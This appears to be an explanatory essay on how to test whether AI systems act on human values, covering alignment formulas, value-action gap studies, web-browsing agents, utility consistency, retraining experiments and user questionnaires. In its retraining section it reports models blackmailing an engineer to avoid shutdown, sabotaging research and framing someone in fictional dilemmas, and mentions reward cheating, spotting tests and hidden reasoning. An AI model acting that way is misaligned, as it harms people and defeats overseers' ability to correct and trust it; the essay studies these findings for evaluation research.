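Suppose Ana's company adopts the three travellers' average of £1.20 per kilogram of CO2, gives the figure to an AI booking assistant, and then has to check that the assistant acts on it. Seeing it book one train proves little, because it may have just taken the first option on the page. The company needs an *operational test*, a procedure whose result settles whether, or how far, the assistant's preferences follow the value.

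Researchers have tried writing a human value as a formula, comparing a system's statements with its choices, checking its choices for consistency, retraining it to see what changes, and asking its users. A system could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

### Writing the value as a formula

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. For a given value, an agent assigns each step a number between −1 and 1, which is positive if the new state is better by that value and negative if it is worse. A rule changes where people's actions lead. The rule's alignment with the value is an average over the steps that are possible once the rule is in force:

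alignment = sum of the preferences for every step on every path / total number of steps

Suppose the company tells the assistant to offer a subsidised train ticket alongside every flight. Staff take the train instead of flying for some journeys, but they also travel more because travel is cheaper for them.

| | Trips | Total CO2 | CO2 per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 | 10 tonnes | 100 kg |
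| Next year | 150 | 12 tonnes | 80 kg |
| The year after | 250 | 15 tonnes | 60 kg |

One way to score protecting nature is by total emissions. If *e* is the old total and *e*′ the new one, let the preference be (*e* − *e*′) divided by the larger of the two. The first step scores (10 − 12)/12 = −0.17 and the second (12 − 15)/15 = −0.20. The average is −0.18, so the rule goes against protecting nature.

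If the company puts emissions per trip into the same formula, the steps score +0.20 and +0.25. The average is about +0.23, so the rule now counts as serving the value of protecting nature. Total emissions seem to me the better measure of harm to the climate, but a travel manager who has no say in how fast the business grows could reasonably defend using emissions per trip.

The assessment also depends on what the subsidy is compared with. Suppose that without it, emissions would have risen to 13 tonnes and then 17, which scores −0.23. By total emissions, the subsidy scores 0.05 better than doing nothing. Sierra and colleagues call this difference *relative alignment*, and it is more useful for deciding whether to adopt the rule.

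In Sierra and colleagues' own example, which is about equality, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The researchers compared a flat tax of a third, an incremental tax that takes 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and no tax. When one player always cooperated and the other chose at random, the incremental tax scored best under a formula based on the gap between the players' totals. The flat tax scored the same as no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the ratio between their totals unchanged. No tax scored best under another formula, and two more formulas showed no difference.

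This reversal is less impressive than it looks. The formula that favoured no tax counts only the player's own gains, so it is odd to call it a version of equality. The two measures of emissions are a fairer example, since people who care about nature use both.

A good score shows that a rule raises the number in the formula, if the predictions about future states are right. The basic version gives every path equal weight, so a one-in-a-thousand disaster counts as much as an ordinary year, though Sierra and colleagues suggest using probabilities where people know them. The score also evaluates only the rule, so it doesn't show whether the assistant would follow the rule when nobody was checking.

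### Comparing words with choices

A more direct approach is to ask a system about a value and then see what it chooses. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) did this with language models in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, using a method they call ValueActionLens. They paired each of 12 countries with each of 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's research, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, making 14,784 actions. The tested models rated their agreement with each value and, separately, picked one of the two actions.

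Words and choices conflicted in only 14–19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. Yet Shen and colleagues conclude that models' stated values match their actions poorly. The main reason is that their headline measure is the F1 score, which here is

F1 = 2 × (cases rejected both times) / (2 × (cases rejected both times) + conflicts)

Suppose that in 100 cases a model's words and choices both favour the value in 75, both reject it in 10, and conflict in 15. They match 85% of the time, but the model's F1 score is 20/35, or 0.57, because the score excludes the 75 cases where both favour the value. GPT-4o-mini's figures were close to these, with conflicts in 15.5% of cases and an F1 score of 0.56.

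Both measures need to be compared with chance. Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would give an F1 score of about 0.3. A model that rejected a fifth of the values at random in each task would give contradictory answers in 32% of cases. So GPT-4o-mini did clearly better than chance on both measures. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, had an F1 score of only 0.18. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, it rejected a value and then picked the action that expressed that value.

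Some of the conflicts may come from the actions themselves. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, instead of giving them unwavering support. Many loyal people would do the same. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found this problem with people, who act on a value only through actions they connect with it. A panel of 27 people checked only a sample of 90 actions.

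The bigger limitation is that picking a description of an action is still answering a question. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied systems that had to act. They built copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and property websites, and had four AI agents use them by clicking and typing on behalf of a fictional user called Sarah. Some instructions gave Sarah a value, such as frugality or tradition. Others gave her a concrete preference, such as saving money or eating vegan food, and the rest gave neither. The team analysed 427 completed runs.

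Both kinds of instruction changed what the agents did. Agents given a value usually had to work out what it implied, for example by deciding that someone who values tradition would like a family-owned café. Those given a preference tended to go straight to a matching filter or search term. Their runs were more predictable, but they were less likely to weigh other considerations.

The agents' explanations weren't a reliable guide to their actions. Some said they would look for a long-established café, then filtered by star rating and took the first result. When buying headphones for Sarah, who is frugal, agents consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. The scoring rules might have missed this because the team counted discounted items as frugal purchases, as well as cheap ones, so an agent could spend more than it needed to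 and still pass.

Agents also searched less when a page had promotional badges. When GPT-4o had a value to follow, it took an average of 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. But only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so the comparison is partly between different tasks. The difference remained after Gebreegziabher and colleagues adjusted for the type of task, though showing agents the same page with and without badges would be a better test.

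The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to distract. Even a perfect result would show only that an agent can follow someone else's values when told to. An agent that bought frugally for Sarah might just as readily buy extravagantly for a user who valued luxury. That would suit Ana's company, which wants an assistant that follows the company's figure. It would be less reassuring to anyone worried about what the assistant does in situations its instructions don't cover. When the agents had no value or preference to follow, they tended to choose cheap and highly rated products.

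### Checking for consistency

If a model has preferences of its own, they should at least fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and made them answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The team put each pair in both orders, to cancel out any habit of picking the first option, and then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

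probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The utilities also partly matched the models' free-form answers. When the team asked questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

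Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and that developers need to control those value systems.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries, changing only whether the scale had a neutral answer. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, which had no neutral answer, but on the five-point scale it chose the middle answer, "no preference", for every pair.

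The Moral Machine's forced choices had the same weakness, and the utility model makes it worse. If GPT-4o regards two outcomes as almost equal but always breaks the tie the same way, the formula treats that consistency as a large difference in utility. But developers may have trained the model to give the neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny favouring one country if asked outright. Whether the forced choice or the neutral answer matters more depends on how the system is used. A system that has to allocate a single kidney can't answer "no preference", so a patient's life could depend on how it breaks ties.

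Khan and colleagues also tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values, using five models from 2024 and 2025:

| Assumption | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: the format doesn't matter | reverse the order of the answers, or ask for a number instead of words | answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries |
| Extrapolation: a few values predict the rest | group countries using some of six cultural dimensions, then compare with the groups from all six | close to random when using only a few dimensions |
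| Steerability: a model can answer as people from a given country would | compare its answers with those of people in 15 countries | people from other countries were a better guide |

The stability result is the most damaging, because reversing a list of answers shouldn't change anyone's values. Extrapolation failed for the human data too, so that result is better evidence about cultural dimensions than about language models. On steerability, the average distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.1 times the distance between people in different countries, or 1.9 times with software-optimised prompts. Part of the gap may arise because national averages tend to be closer together than individual answers, but a model that can stand in for Nigerians should match their answers more closely than a survey of Germans does.

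Mazeika and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Khan and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options and used one format, so they could find a consistent ranking within that format. Khan and colleagues changed the format, and the gambling experiments revealed reversals in the same way.

### Whether the preferences do anything

Neither design shows whether a model's preferences affect its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's utilities using forced choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

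The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts, all as entries in a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told them in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Half the time this was an outcome the model ranked highly, such as saving the lives of its favoured group, and the rest of the time it was one the model ranked low. Other AI models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry would fund. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways for comparison.

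| Entry tested | Compared with | How often it won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| high-ranked outcome | low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| explicit demand for effort | no such demand | 76.8% |
| "world-class" writer | "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% |

The margin of error on the first figure runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the models' own preferences is small at most. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

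This doesn't prove that the preferences are unreal. A good translator works equally carefully whichever charity gets the fee, and a company would want its assistant to do the same. The forced choices may also have exaggerated the preferences. If a model would say "no preference" between two groups when given that option, there is no reason to expect it to work harder for one of them. The harmful outcomes did affect the quality of the work, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, which suggests that outcomes can affect a model's behaviour when the stakes are clear enough.

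Consistency is a separate worry when a model estimates *someone else's* preferences. Some systems have a language model turn a user's description of what they want into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that a single stable utility, measured in dollars, cannot reproduce the averages of such numbers. An assistant that worked out Ana's *k* from a conversation might therefore get different figures depending on how it phrased the question.

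Passing these consistency tests also doesn't show that a model's values are good. A model that ranked dirty rivers above clean ones every time, in every format, would pass them all.

### Retraining the model

With an AI model, researchers can come much closer than they can with Ana to observing the same agent with and without a value. They can copy it, give one copy extra training, and put both copies in the same situation.

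Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In earlier tests, AI models faced fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

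| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar examples, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| more of these examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising. Training on conversations in which the AI only advises a person with a dilemma worked as well as training on about 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test, even though in the test the AI itself has the dilemma and can act.

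Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained this way did best overall in the team's broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test without improving the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations if its developer trained it on something close to the test.

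Claude produced the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so being unlike the test wasn't enough to make the advice work. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than giving examples of the behaviour alone. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons.

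In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

As with the documentary about emissions, the material may have affected the model's preferences through something other than a value. The advice might have made the model care more about honesty, or it might have made the model better at spotting when someone is probably testing its ethics. The broader audit makes the second explanation less likely, but the model could have recognized the audit as a test too. A researcher could check by comparing the two copies on ordinary work with no obvious dilemma.

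Other evidence suggests that such successes are not typical. Lindsey (2026), also from Anthropic, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That fits the table, where the most obvious method had one of the weakest effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on documents doesn't protect a model against the broad misbehaviour that can develop when it learns to cheat for rewards. Improvements that last through ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore not last when the rewards favour cheating.

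Reading a model's written reasoning used to be one way to tell whether it had absorbed a value or only recognised a test. Lindsey warns that this is getting harder because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity. These methods could help researchers distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, but researchers still have to establish what the activity represents.

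### Asking the users

Users can't see a model's internal activity, but they can say whether it seems to care about what they care about. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure this perception, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*.

The researchers started with 1,429 questions from earlier studies, removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, and had seven experts rate the remaining 274. About 600 people (the paper gives both 607 and 601) then answered the best 106 questions after seeing an AI system at work in a video or a written conversation. The researchers dropped careless responses, which left 518, and looked for questions whose answers were correlated. After a check on a separate sample of 259 people, 13 questions remained.

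Eight of them measure *value understanding*, with statements such as "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes." The other five measure *value manifestation*, or whether the system's actions fit what the user wanted. These five are negative, for example "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action." People answer from 1 to 5, and the researcher subtracts each negative answer from 6, so that a higher score is always better. The overall score is the average of the two parts:

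overall = (understanding + manifestation) / 2

Suppose Ana's assistant talks sympathetically about the climate and then books a flight she didn't want. She might give it 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, for an overall score of 3. A curt assistant that books the right train might get 2 and 4, for the same overall score. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both parts of the score. They also advise using the scores only for comparisons, since nobody yet knows what a normal score is.

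The answers within each part are highly consistent, with alphas of 0.91 for manifestation and 0.89 for understanding. The scale also distinguishes better systems from worse ones. People gave higher scores to a self-driving car that waited for oncoming traffic than to one that made a risky turn. They also preferred a travel agent that planned a budget trip to London, England, to one that planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The scores differed by 0.81 and 0.96 standard deviations for manifestation, and by 0.24 and 0.45 for understanding.

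Sending someone to the wrong London looks more like incompetence than bad values, though. Manifestation also correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the system's reliability and competence. A low score could therefore mean that an assistant has the wrong priorities or is bad at booking tickets. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare an assistant that makes mistakes with one that skilfully pursues something the user doesn't want.

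The participants also had little at stake, since they were judging scenes that the researchers had prepared, and they all came from the US or the UK. People who have used an assistant for months might answer differently.

Even then, the scale would measure only what users perceive. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might one day train AI systems to score higher on it, but warn that a system could learn to *appear* understanding. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on users' impressions.

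An assistant can earn a score it doesn't deserve without deceiving anyone. Forgetful Ana books by time and price, so she may be delighted with an assistant that always finds her a quick, cheap flight. The company could show a random half of its staff the emissions from their recent trips before they fill in the questionnaire. If that half gave the assistant lower scores than the other half, some of its good ratings would have depended on users not knowing the emissions from the trips it booked.
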